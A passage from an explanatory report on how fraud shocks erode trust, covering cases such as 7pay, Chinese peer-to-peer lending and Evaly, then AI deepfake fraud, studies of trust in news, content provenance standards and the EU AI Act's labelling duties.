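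The most important difference between email filtering and call signing may be that filtering removed the bad messages and left the good ones. Users opened their inboxes every day and found mostly real messages from people they knew or shops they had bought from. Call signing marks some of the good calls but doesn't remove the junk calls, so people who don't answer keep missing the good ones too.

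Pew didn't test whether filters caused the recovery, and other things changed too. The share of users who had received pornographic spam, the kind that bothered people most, fell from 71% to 52%. People also got better at handling spam, and the share who had clicked a link in a spam email fell from 33% in 2003 to 23%. Email had no good substitute at work, and it doesn't interrupt people the way a phone call does. Its recovery therefore doesn't show that a better filter alone would get people to answer their phones.

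### 7pay

Seven & i Holdings, which owns 7-Eleven in Japan, launched a phone payment service called 7pay on 1 July 2019 at more than 20,000 shops. Customers began reporting thefts the next day. On 4 July the company estimated that thieves had taken ¥55 million from about 900 customers, stopped new registrations and top-ups, and promised compensation, The Japan Times (2019) reported. The final count was ¥38.6 million (about $364,000) from 808 customers, according to Mobile World Live. The average loss was about ¥48,000 per customer.

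The company thought thieves had probably tried email addresses and passwords stolen from other websites, which worked because many people reuse them. It admitted that it hadn't properly considered a second login step. PYMNTS's *Hackers Make Off With $500K From 7-Eleven Japan App* describes a cruder flaw that let anyone who knew a customer's email address, phone number and date of birth have a password reset sent to a different address. The app filled in 1 January 2019 for customers who hadn't entered a birth date.

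On 1 August the company announced that it would close 7pay at the end of September. Seven Bank's *Notice Concerning Discontinuation in Part of Business by Our Equity-Method Affiliates* (2019) reproduces the statement, in which the company gave three reasons: a proper fix would take a long time, customers could only spend their existing balances in the meantime, and customers were still worried.

The company closed 7pay, so customers never had the chance to return to a repaired service. Customers' worry was one of its reasons for closing, but it published no figures on how many had stopped using the service. Evidence from breaches elsewhere suggests that most customers would have returned to an established service. But 7pay had been open for only a few days, so its customers had almost no trouble-free payments to weigh against the bad news. They could also easily switch to nanaco, the same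 company's electronic money, which was already popular and kept working. It is unclear where they went.

### Chinese peer-to-peer lending

Peer-to-peer lending platforms let savers lend to strangers online, usually at much higher interest rates than banks paid. At the peak, more than 5,000 operated in China. One of the largest, Ezubao, turned out to be a fraud. By early 2016 the authorities had found that it had taken more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.6 billion) from around 900,000 investors, mostly for loans to borrowers it had invented.

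A bigger wave came in the summer of 2018, when well over a hundred platforms failed in July alone. Some were frauds, others had lent badly, and distrust may have caused some of the rest to fail. A platform that lends out savers' money for a year but lets them withdraw after a month can repay those who leave only with money from new savers. If news of a fraud elsewhere scares off new savers, the platform runs out of cash even if every borrower is paying on time, and to its savers this looks like another fraud.

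Savers couldn't easily tell sound platforms from unsound ones, which also listed loans and paid interest on time until they stopped paying. Because savers could move their money to a bank or a money market fund within days, the rush to withdraw in 2018 is evidence of lost trust.

Regulators pushed the remaining peer-to-peer lending platforms in China to close or become other kinds of lender, and in November 2020 they announced that none was still operating. Guo Shuqing, then head of the banking regulator, had said that August that investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion). Since regulators forced the closures, the end of the industry doesn't show that savers had abandoned it for good. Some might have returned to a few well-supervised platforms if the government had allowed them to operate.

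### Evaly and escrow in Bangladesh

Evaly, an online marketplace that opened in Dhaka in December 2018, grew by offering large discounts to customers who paid in advance. If it sold a motorcycle worth 100,000 taka for 60,000, a hundred customers would pay 6 million taka, enough to buy only 60 motorcycles. The other 40 customers would have to wait for money from the next hundred, so the scheme could work only as long as orders kept growing. According to The Business Standard's *Evaly...reckless or clever?*, the central bank found that Evaly spent 3.57 taka for every taka it earned. When it failed to deliver, it sometimes refunded the full market price instead of what the customer had paid, which attracted more customers.

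Evaly had many imitators. Bangladeshi online sellers together normally took in 5–5.5 billion taka a month, but in the four months from March to June 2021, 25 firms took in 60.5 billion (about $710 million), according to The Daily Star's *Ponzi schemes brought them Tk 6,050cr in just 4 months*. A central bank inspection then showed that Evaly owed more than 4 billion taka, far more than it could cover. Police arrested its managing director that September, and the company shut its office.

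Customers at other shops had already become more careful. They placed 2.43 million orders in July, 2% fewer than in June, and the value of purchases fell to a five-month low (The Daily Star's *E-commerce transactions hit five-month low*). Part of the fall must come from the end of the discounts, which had inflated the spring figures. The change in how customers wanted to pay is a better sign of distrust. At Babycare, a baby products shop that had not cheated anyone, cash on delivery rose by 20–30%, according to its chairman in The Daily Star's *Card use recovers slowly*. The online grocer Chaldal had not cheated anyone either, but its chief executive told The Daily Star that winning customers' trust was its main challenge for 2022 and that other firms' failures had stalled growth.

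In response, the central bank introduced escrow in July 2021. The buyer pays a third party, which passes the money to the seller only after the goods arrive and returns it to the buyer if they don't. New rules also required sellers to deliver within five days of an advance payment and let buyers cancel an order and recover their money, according to The Business Standard.

Escrow would have made Evaly's scheme impossible, because Evaly couldn't have used one customer's payment to buy another customer's motorcycle. Buyers also don't need to work out which sellers are honest, as long as they trust whoever holds the money. Honest sellers have to wait longer for their money, but cash on delivery has the same drawback. Babycare's money, for example, was getting stuck for days with delivery firms. Cash on delivery also lets buyers refuse the parcel at the door.

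It does not help people who have already lost their money. The government found 5.34 billion taka in the central bank's escrow system and has refunded 4.76 billion of it to 95,923 customers, about 50,000 taka each, according to The Daily Star's *Customers still chasing refunds after e-commerce scams*. One customer who ordered goods worth 350,000 taka from another marketplace, Qcoom, in June 2021 was still waiting for the goods or a refund. Nobody has established how much the firms took in total, so the refunds may be a small part of that total.

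### When people stay away

| | Easy substitute? | Could users see a repair? | Could they tell who was honest? | Did they keep dealing with honest parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown calls | Yes, voicemail and texts | No | No | Only through messages |
| Email | Not at work | Yes, a cleaner inbox | Mostly | Yes |
| 7pay | Yes | No, it closed first | Only one company to judge | No |
| Chinese lending | Yes, banks | No | No | Less and less |
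| Bangladeshi shops | Yes, cash on delivery | Partly, through escrow | No, but escrow made it matter less | Yes |

Five cases can't show which condition matters most, especially since two of the services shut down. The most useful comparison is between phone calls and email, because both stayed open to everyone and filled up with junk.

What people switch to seems to matter as much as how easy the switch is. Bangladeshi shoppers who switched to cash on delivery still bought from the same shops, and each parcel that arrived was some evidence that the shops could be trusted, whereas Chinese savers who moved their money to banks learned nothing more about the platforms. Voicemail falls between the two because a clinic can still reach a patient, but only if it leaves a message and she listens to it and believes it came from the clinic.

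## What AI-made fakes do to fraud and to trust in genuine content

A clinic that leaves a voicemail relies on the patient believing the message is genuine. Until recently, recognising the nurse's voice was good evidence that it was. Generative AI can now copy a voice from recordings, imitate a particular person's writing, and make pictures and videos of events that never happened. Thieves use these fakes, which researchers call deepfakes, to steal money, and people who know about them may start to doubt genuine messages too.

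### How AI changes a deception shock

AI makes each fraud attempt cheaper. Someone running an investment scam by hand may chat with a target for weeks before asking for money, so he has to pick people who seem likely to pay. In a hypothetical case where a successful scam brings in $500 and working on one target costs $2 in wages, he breaks even if one target in 250 pays. If a chatbot does the same work for 5 cents, he breaks even at one in 10,000, so he can profit from approaching people he would once have ignored. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), criminals already use AI chat tools to hold thousands of personalised conversations at once.

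Most people targeted by the extra scams won't fall for them. If one in 1,000 pays, the other 999 lose nothing but have another reason to distrust strangers who write to them, so trust in strangers can fall much faster than losses rise. British figures fit this pattern. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, saw 62% more scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025, according to its foreword to UK Finance's annual report. Cases of authorised fraud across the industry rose by only 7%. But the two figures cover different sets of banks, and better blocking could also explain the gap.

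AI also removes some old warning signs. Clumsy wording used to give many scam messages away, and speakers of less common languages had some protection because few foreign scammers could write in those languages. A chatbot can write fluent Finnish or copy the tone of a company's chief executive.

Cloned voices and faces may matter more for trust, because they let thieves pose as someone the victim already believes. In what the FBI calls distress scams, a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble who needs money immediately. Other thieves email an employee to order a transfer, then confirm it by phone in the finance director's voice. Fake videos show celebrities and executives recommending investment clubs.

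After an ordinary fraud, people often turn to people and businesses they already know. The Ugandans and Kenyans in the ratings pilot mostly stayed with a familiar agent, and British scam victims moved towards familiar retailers. This is sensible when the danger comes from strangers, but it works less well if a thief can sound like a daughter or a boss.

Finally, AI fakes keep arriving, with no start or end date, and no company can announce that it has fixed the problem. The Target breach, by contrast, had a date, and Thailand's panic over suspended accounts lasted weeks.

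In the counting model, a sudden shock can drive out customers who would be safe, but people react too slowly to a gradual rise in fraud and can stay when they ought to leave. The customer in that example pays once a day and should leave once more than one payment in 41 (2.4%) goes to a thief. Suppose fraud starts at 1% of payments and rises by one percentage point a year. It passes 2.4% after about 17 months. But her estimate also counts the earlier, safer payments, so it doesn't pass 2.4% for almost three years, when nearly 4% of payments are fraudulent.

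A gradual rise is also harder to study. AI fakes reach every country and channel at about the same time, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Most of the evidence therefore comes from complaints, surveys and experiments.

### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center published its first count of AI-linked fraud in April 2026. It recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses for 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The table compares AI-linked losses with total losses for each type of crime, using figures from PPC Land and the FBI's brochure.

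| Type of crime | AI-linked losses | All losses | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 1% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Personal data breach | $19 million | $1.3 billion | 1% |
| Employment scams | $13 million | $363 million | 4% |
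| All complaints | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4% |

In business email compromise, a thief poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Distress scams, the best-known use of voice cloning, cost victims a little over $5 million, or about $1 of every $4,000 that people reported losing.

FBI analysts count a complaint as AI-linked only if the person who filed it mentioned AI. The true number is probably much higher, since a victim who mistook a chatbot for a financial adviser has no reason to mention AI. Many victims don't even know they are being scammed, including 78% of the 3,780 people the FBI contacted in 2025 because it believed cryptocurrency investment scammers had targeted them.

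The count may also be too high, because some people blame AI without evidence. A complaint about a fake "AI trading robot" mentions AI even if the thieves used none, and if the analysts counted such complaints, part of the $632 million didn't involve AI-made fakes. Some scams that did use AI would also have worked without it, so the total doesn't measure how much extra fraud AI caused. The FBI had no AI category in 2024, so nobody can use its figures to tell how fast the problem is growing.

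Investment complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $145,000, compared with about $21,000 for complaints of all kinds. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-linked complaints but suffered 39% of the losses.

Britain's figures can't show how much fraud involves AI because UK Finance classifies authorised fraud by the story criminals tell their victims, not the tools they use. UK Finance's (2026) press release on its annual report links the surge in authorised fraud to criminals' use of AI, but a breakdown by type of scam only partly supports this.

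Losses to people posing as the police or a bank fell in 2025 to £55.5 million, their lowest level since 2020, and losses to fake chief executives fell to £5.6 million. This suggests that voice cloning is not yet driving fraud, since it should increase losses to impersonation. Losses rose by 35%, to £437 million, for scams in which victims pay the person they mean to pay, such as a bogus investment adviser or an online lover. AI may have contributed to this rise, because a chatbot can cheaply supply the weeks of persuasive conversation these scams involve.

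UK Finance offers other explanations. Name checks and warnings work better against impersonation than against these scams, and many cases banks recorded in 2025 probably began earlier, when AI tools were weaker.

### The quiz at the Süddeutsche Zeitung

Far more people hear about AI fakes than lose money to them. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante, Hagemeister and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment on how hearing about these fakes affects people's trust in genuine news. The experiment was run with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, where Hagemeister works. The figures here come from the version of the paper presented in July 2026.

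Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and 1% of its website's visitors through a pop-up, to take a quiz. About half of the 17,199 people who took it were randomly assigned a quiz on AI images. They saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-made image, and had to say whether AI had made the left one, the right one, both or neither. The others saw real photographs and had to say which countries they were taken in.

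On average, people in the AI group answered 28% of the questions correctly, compared with 88% in the other group. Each question had four possible answers, so random guessing would give 25%. About 36% of the AI group got all three questions wrong, and 2% got all three right.

The quiz raised people's concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a typical reader from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. Their trust in every outlet the survey asked about also fell, but only by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, which moves a typical reader to the 48th percentile.

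| Outlet | Trust without the AI quiz (0 to 3) | Change after the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.02 |
| Public broadcasters ARD and ZDF | 2.80 | −0.02 |
| *Bild*, a tabloid | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.03 |

Readers trusted the newspaper slightly less but used it more. Among the roughly 6,000 participants whom the researchers could link to browsing records, those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the others over the next three days. The gap then shrank, and after the first five days it was too small to distinguish from chance. The increase came entirely from people who already read a lot.

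Five months later, people in the AI group were 1.1 percentage points more likely to still be subscribers. Since only about 3.5% of participants had cancelled, this cut cancellations by roughly a third. Campante and colleagues estimate that keeping these subscribers would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. But the result is based on about 35 fewer cancellations among roughly 3,000 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2 points. It is also surprising that three pairs of pictures should affect cancellations months after the effect on visits had faded. When asked, participants who took the AI quiz weren't willing to pay any more for the newspaper.

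The version by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) reported a fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations, twice the newer estimate. It also gave the gain in subscriptions as 1.1% instead of 1.1 percentage points, but these are nearly the same when about 96% of people stay subscribed.

The worry didn't seem to last. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no difference between the AI group and the others in concern about misinformation or trust in any outlet. The estimate for concern is precise enough to rule out an effect half as large as the original. This sample's trust was hard to lower, though, because its members gave the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* an average trust score of 2.997 out of 3.

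### Why lower trust can mean more readers

Campante and colleagues explain their results with a model in which readers want accurate news and rely less on sources that tend to make larger errors. AI fakes make every source less accurate, but a careful newspaper can keep some of them out.

A simplified version of the model with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a reader gets news from a newspaper with an error of 1 and from social media with an error of 4, and weights each source by one divided by its error. The newspaper then supplies 80% of what she believes. If AI fakes add 4 to both errors, the newspaper's rises to 5 and social media's to 8, so the newspaper's share falls to about 62%. But if the newspaper's checks keep out nine-tenths of the added error, its error rises only to 1.4 and its share grows to 85%. In that case, she is right to trust the newspaper a little less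 because it has become less accurate, but she relies on it more because social media has become much worse.

In this example, the newspaper gains only if it keeps out more than three-quarters of the added error. A mediocre outlet would lose both trust and readers.

The main limit of the experiment is its participants. About 94% were already subscribers, and they gave the newspaper almost the highest possible score. Such readers can turn to the newspaper when they learn that they can't judge a picture. The experiment can't show what happens to people who trust no newspaper and get all their news from TikTok. The quiz also came from the newspaper, so readers may have rewarded it for the help as well as turning to it for accuracy. Nobody in the experiment had been cheated, so it resembles the studies of alarming news about payment cards more than the studies of victims.

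Campante and colleagues ran a second trial in September and October 2025, described in the registration *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante et al., 2025). It covered about 150,000 people, again all subscribers, and a third of them got a guide to spotting fake videos. The researchers have posted no results there.

### Teaching people to spot fakes

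Most of the quiz-takers could not spot AI images. Training people to spot them could lead them to call more things fake without making them better at telling which ones are. In earlier research, tips about deepfakes helped people recognise fake images but also made them doubt more of the real ones.

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tried to avoid this. They divided 1,200 American adults at random into a group with no training and five groups that each got one of the following:

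- written tips on common errors, such as merged fingers or impossible shadows
- the same tips with example images
- a game in which players click on the error before time runs out
- ten rounds of guessing whether an image was real, with immediate feedback
- a short explanation of how AI generates images

Everyone then judged five real images and ten fakes, and the researchers invited them back two weeks later to judge a different set. Training improved people's recognition of fakes by up to 13 percentage points and left their recognition of real images about the same.

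That is a better result than the Nigerian fraud training achieved. But even a very small loss of trust in real images would matter outside the laboratory, where fakes are usually much rarer than in the test. Suppose someone sees 1,000 images and ten are fake. If training raises her detection rate from 60% to 73%, she catches about one more fake. If it also makes her reject one more real image in 100, she wrongly rejects about ten more real images. The experiment, with about 200 people per group and five real images per person, was far too small to detect a one-point change.

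The training may also go out of date. Geissler and colleagues made their example images with DALL-E 3, a 2023 image generator, and chose ones with visible mistakes. As generators improve, these mistakes become rarer, and people who have learned to look for extra fingers may assume an image without them is genuine.

Looking for flaws can also make people doubt genuine recordings of poor quality. In experiments run in 2023, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026, *Is Seeing Believing?*) showed Americans a video lesson about viruses. Viewers who saw the same recording with a faint, drifting double image laid over it found the lesson less credible than those who saw the original. In another experiment, a deepfake of the presenter's face or voice also lowered credibility, but viewers learned about as much.

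People react to visible faults, but these faults are not a reliable sign of deception. A bank adviser on a bad video connection may look less believable than a thief with good software.

### Suspicion of AI in book reviews

Readers also suspect that AI wrote a text when no quiz or warning has prompted them to. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories and examined the 863 that gave one to three stars. An AI model rated how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. A second model gave almost the same ratings on a sample.

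Reviewers suspected AI in 38 of these critical reviews (4.4%). The share was highest for books about generative AI, at 35%, though that is only 13 of 37 reviews. Gardening books came second at 5.7%, with some readers complaining of authors who seemed not to exist and pictures that looked AI-made.

Dibia distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. Some reviewers use "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or repetitive writing. In other cases, several people independently point to concrete evidence in the same book, such as pasted ChatGPT answers. A marketplace could treat the second kind as a warning, but star ratings can hide such reports, as eBay's ratings hid bad sellers. The book that reviewers most often suspected averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

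Dibia deliberately collected harsh reviews, and Amazon showed him the ones that other customers had found most helpful, so the 4.4% isn't the share of readers who suspect AI. It also doesn't measure how many of the books AI wrote. He cites research in which AI text appeared in more than half of new book releases in 2025, and experiments in which people recognised AI-written personal profiles only 50–52% of the time. Many readers of AI text probably don't notice it, and some who complain are probably wrong.

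Human authors whom readers wrongly suspect of using AI are in the same position as the honest newcomers in Tirole's marketplace. Dibia cites earlier work which found that people rate AI-written content lower when they believe they are seeing a mix of AI and human writing. Buyers who can't tell the two apart may distrust every unfamiliar author, including those who wrote their books themselves.

### The liar's dividend

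If people know that recordings can be faked, someone caught in a genuine recording can claim it is fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on whether politicians gain support by dismissing true stories as false. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, and some then got an invented response in which the politician denied the story. The denial left the politician with more support than an apology or silence did. Denials worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and they didn't reduce people's general trust in the media. Convincing fake video has become much easier to make since then, so denials may now work better against video.

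Two real cases from Sudan had opposite results. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied reactions on X during the war that began in April 2023 between the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces. That summer someone leaked a recording in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and others expressed damaging views about the 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol said his opponents had made it with AI. The recording was authentic, and people rejected his claim in 91% of 105 popular comments under his statement. Some argued that AI couldn't yet produce such local jargon, private jokes and overlapping voices, while others thought he was a liar.

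The false claim that the paramilitary leader Hemedti had died was much more successful than Ardol's excuse. Supporters of the army dismissed later recordings of him as AI-made. Mohamed cites a survey of 378 people who had seen a video of him from after his supposed death, in which only 52.6% believed the video was real. The rest distrusted it or weren't sure, although detection software had found no sign of a fake. Many Sudanese wanted Hemedti dead, while few had any reason to want Ardol's excuse to be true.

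People also relied little on technical evidence when they rejected an actual fake. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted an AI-made recording in which the army's commander seemed to order attacks on civilians. About 82% of 106 popular comments expressed distrust, but only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI. Commenters mostly attacked the presenter or defended the army, and some accepted the recording as real and justified the orders.

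Comments are weak evidence of what people believe, since they come only from those who care enough to write. Mohamed also counted distrust of the post's general message as well as of the recording, and the samples are too small for a fine comparison. Still, people seem to have based most of these judgements on politics and reputation, and a skilful fake that suited its audience might have met much less distrust.

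A customer who regretted a transfer she had approved by phone could use the same excuse and claim that a thief had cloned her voice. If enough people did this, banks would become more suspicious of customers whose voices really had been cloned.

### Are fears of a collapse in trust overdrawn?

Campante and colleagues conclude that the spread of convincing fakes need not lead to the outcome some fear, in which people stop believing everything. There is a good case for an even stronger conclusion.

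People have always judged most information by its source rather than by inspecting it for signs of forgery. Anyone could type a false letter or invent a quotation, so readers asked who had sent it and whether that person had been reliable before. If pictures and recordings become as easy to fake as text, people can treat them the same way. Readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* did so when they learned that they couldn't tell real pictures from fakes. They became very slightly more sceptical, turned to a source they trusted, and within a year showed no sign of extra worry. Sudanese commenters also judged recordings mainly by who had posted them, which could mislead them as well as help them.

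The figures for actual harm support the same conclusion. AI-linked cases made up 4% of the losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. British losses to impersonation fell while cloning tools spread. Mohamed found that even during a war, AI-made disinformation was rare in Sudanese feeds compared with false text and real footage shown out of context. Americans also kept using email through a flood of spam, which gives some reason for optimism.

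Each of these points has a weakness. The FBI's figure leaves out victims who didn't realise AI was involved. Email users could keep trusting people they knew, whereas many people stopped answering calls from unknown numbers long before cloned voices became common. In Sudan, judging a recording by its source led many people to wrongly deny that a man was alive.

The most serious problem is that people can fall back on a trusted source only if they can recognise it. The newspaper's subscribers can do that fairly easily by opening its app or typing its address. Someone who answers a call from her bank, her boss or her son has to recognise the caller by voice, and without provenance (a verifiable record of where a message came from) she may be unable to tell the real caller from a good voice clone. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment tested fake pictures from outside the trusted source, not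 fakes of the source itself. For fraud, fakes of the source are the greater danger, and they threaten the habit of turning to a trusted source, which kept the newspaper's readers loyal.

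## Which repairs carry over to AI-enabled deception

A customer who can't tell her bank's adviser from a cloned voice can still hang up and ring the number on her bank card. An example with invented numbers shows what that option is worth. An unexpected call is worth 10 to her if it is genuine and she acts on it. It costs her 200 if she believes a fake. Ignoring a call gains and costs nothing. If p is the share of calls that are genuine, acting on every call is worth on average

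10p − 200(1 − p) = 210p − 200.

That is positive only if p exceeds 200/210, or about 95%. Suppose she can check each call by another route at a cost of 1, and the check exposes every fake. The average call is then worth 10p − 1, so she gains from taking calls as long as more than 10% are genuine.

If fakes rise from 3% to 30% of calls, a customer who can't check whether a call is real should stop acting on calls altogether. For a customer who can, the average value of a call falls only from 8.7 to 6. Easy checking therefore matters more as fakes become more common. But a check that takes 1 off the value of a call is worthwhile only if more than one call in 200 is fake.

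Real checks are worse than this one because some cost more, thieves can fake some, and people skip them when a caller insists there is no time. The table shows how the answer changes.

| Assumption | Share of calls that must be genuine |
|---|---|
| She acts on every call | 95% |
| She gets half of any loss refunded, but doesn't check | 91% |
| She judges by ear and catches 60% of fakes | 89% |
| She checks every call, at a cost of 1 | 10% |
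| She checks every call, at a cost of 5 | 50% |
| One fake in ten passes her check | 70% |
| She skips one check in ten | 70% |

A small failure rate does a lot of damage because one believed fake cancels the gain from 20 genuine calls.

The 60% figure for judging by ear comes from research by Barrington and colleagues, cited in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), in which people recognised an AI-made voice as AI about 60% of the time and mistook a clone for the person it copied about 80% of the time. Listeners did worse in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), where 47 people were asked to mark the parts of 20 recordings that sounded artificial, and their detection of fully synthetic speech was below chance.

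### Calling back and code words

Calling back works because a thief who can copy an adviser's voice usually doesn't control the bank's phone line. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, advises people to call back on a number they already trust instead of the one that called them.

A trustworthy number can be hard to find. According to an FBI alert, scammers posing as staff of the bureau's complaint centre have built fake websites and targeted people who had already lost money. A victim who searched online for the centre could end up on one of those sites. And if a thief has moved a daughter's phone number to his own SIM card, as some mobile money thieves do, he would answer the call-back himself.

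A more ordinary problem is that checking a call can take more effort than the call was worth, as when a patient waits 20 minutes to reach her clinic's switchboard and the staff then can't find out who rang her. The clinic could fix much of this by publishing one number and logging outgoing calls where switchboard staff can see them.

A 2025 Australian standard requires phone companies to label texts from unregistered sender names "Unverified" and group them separately. *BVI* (2026), a paper on verifying callers' identity claims, points out that voice calls have no equivalent, since call signing covers the phone number but not the organisation the caller claims to represent. Bank customers therefore have less evidence of who is contacting them by phone than by text, even though a scammer on the phone can adapt to what they say.

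The FBI (2024) recommends that families agree on a secret word or phrase. The National Cybersecurity Alliance adds that it shouldn't be a birthday or a pet's name, and that people should practise using it and never share it online. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and partially sighted people prove their identity, one participant's family adopted code words after scammers used AI-made voices to target older people they knew with fake emergencies. Another participant noted that blind people can't use many visual checks, so AI may threaten them most through voice.

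A family code word fails if a frightened parent says it before the caller does. A thief can also claim that the child is too badly hurt to remember it. Strangers don't share a code word, so it doesn't help with a first call from a hospital.

Reasoning supports both methods more than trials do. The closest test is the Ugandan audio game, which taught mobile money users a similar habit and reduced the share who lost money. The game dealt with ordinary payment scams, so applying its result to cloned voices is an inference.

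### Signed pictures and recordings

A newspaper can't agree a code word with millions of readers, but it can sign its pictures so that their computers can check them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose participants include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a standard for this. Its content credentials are signed records of where a file came from and what has happened to it. For a news photograph, they work like this:

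1. The camera takes the picture and records details such as the time and the device.
2. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone changed the picture.
3. It puts the hash and the details into a record, signs the record with a secret key and attaches it to the file.
4. The picture editor's software adds a new signed record listing the edits, including any that used AI.
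5. The reader's app recalculates the hash, checks the signature with a matching public key, and looks up whether the signer is on a list of trusted ones.
6. If everything fits, the app shows a badge that the reader can open to see the picture's history.

A valid credential shows that the file hasn't changed since a particular device or program signed it. It doesn't prove that the picture is true, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues explain in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene. The reader still has to decide whether to trust the signer, much as the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s readers relied on the newspaper.

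Credentials are also easy to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them. While few pictures have credentials, a missing one is therefore weak evidence that a picture is fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 pictures are fake and that 5% of the genuine ones carry a credential. A reader can rely on those 45. Among the other 955, 10.5% are fake, barely above the original 10%. If 95% of genuine pictures had credentials, 69% of the pictures without one would be fake, and she would be right to suspect them. But she would then also suspect the 45 genuine pictures without credentials.

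The standard partly remedies lost records by letting the tool that makes a picture add an invisible watermark, which software can use to find a stored copy of the record online. Young and colleagues consider a signed record linked to a watermark the most promising combination. They also warn about attacks that make genuine content look synthetic. For example, someone could use an AI editor to change a small corner of a real photograph, so that a careless website labels the whole picture as AI-made.

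Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found more basic faults. The standard doesn't require apps to check whether a manufacturer has cancelled a signing certificate. Nikon cancelled a certificate after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an AI image. Months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, while another company's tool reported it as invalid. The researchers also changed the location recorded in a Google phone's photograph without breaking the signature. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's election authority passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

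They conclude that nobody should yet rely on the system for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Google's phone and version 2.3 of the standard now include some of the changes they suggested. But an app that marks a forgery as authentic is like the check in the worked example that one fake in ten can pass. Such an app may be worse than no check if it leads people to stop looking for other evidence.

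### Whether labels raise trust

Few people will open a picture's signing record, so social media platforms are supposed to read these marks and show a plain label. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested this by uploading marked images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of them and often removed the marks. The study also collected posts on sensitive subjects, and experts picked out the deepfakes. The platforms had labelled only 33% of these, and the median deepfake had 160,000 views.

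Better label coverage might not make people much better at judging what is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 Americans and Europeans news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-made images or ordinary photographs. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the images were labeled and 82.1% when they weren't. But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and people who saw labels on some posts became more likely to believe false claims that came with ordinary photographs. Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

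Participants used information about how an image was made to judge whether the claim was true. If people on social media do the same, labeling some deepfakes could make the two-thirds without a label more believable.

Nor do labels reliably raise trust in what they describe:

- *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a random sample of British adults, found that an AI label made people rate an article as less accurate but had limited wider effects.
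- In Erscoi and Kinnunen's listening test, some participants saw a note saying that the recording came from a trusted source. It made no overall difference to how well they detected fake speech.
- LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, gave 15 viewers detailed notes on how creators had used AI. Viewers used the notes to judge posts, but approving of a note didn't consistently lead them to trust the picture.

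LeeYouk also cites 13 experiments in which people were trusted less after disclosing that they had used AI. Honest creators therefore have a reason not to disclose it, and thieves wouldn't disclose it anyway. None of these tests followed people who had been deceived, so they can't show whether labels would bring such people back to a service they had left.

### The European duty to mark AI-made content

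Marking is now partly a legal requirement in the European Union. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets the duties in the table, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

| Who | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of chatbots and similar systems | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
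| Makers of AI that generates text, images, audio or video | Put machine-readable marks in what it produces | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Businesses and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes | Label them so that people can see or hear the label | 2 August 2026 |
| Businesses and professionals who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest | Label it, unless a person has reviewed it or has editorial control | 2 August 2026 |

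Fines for breaching the AI Act's transparency requirements can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that the code generally calls for AI companies to use several layers of marking. This should help when a screenshot removes one of them.

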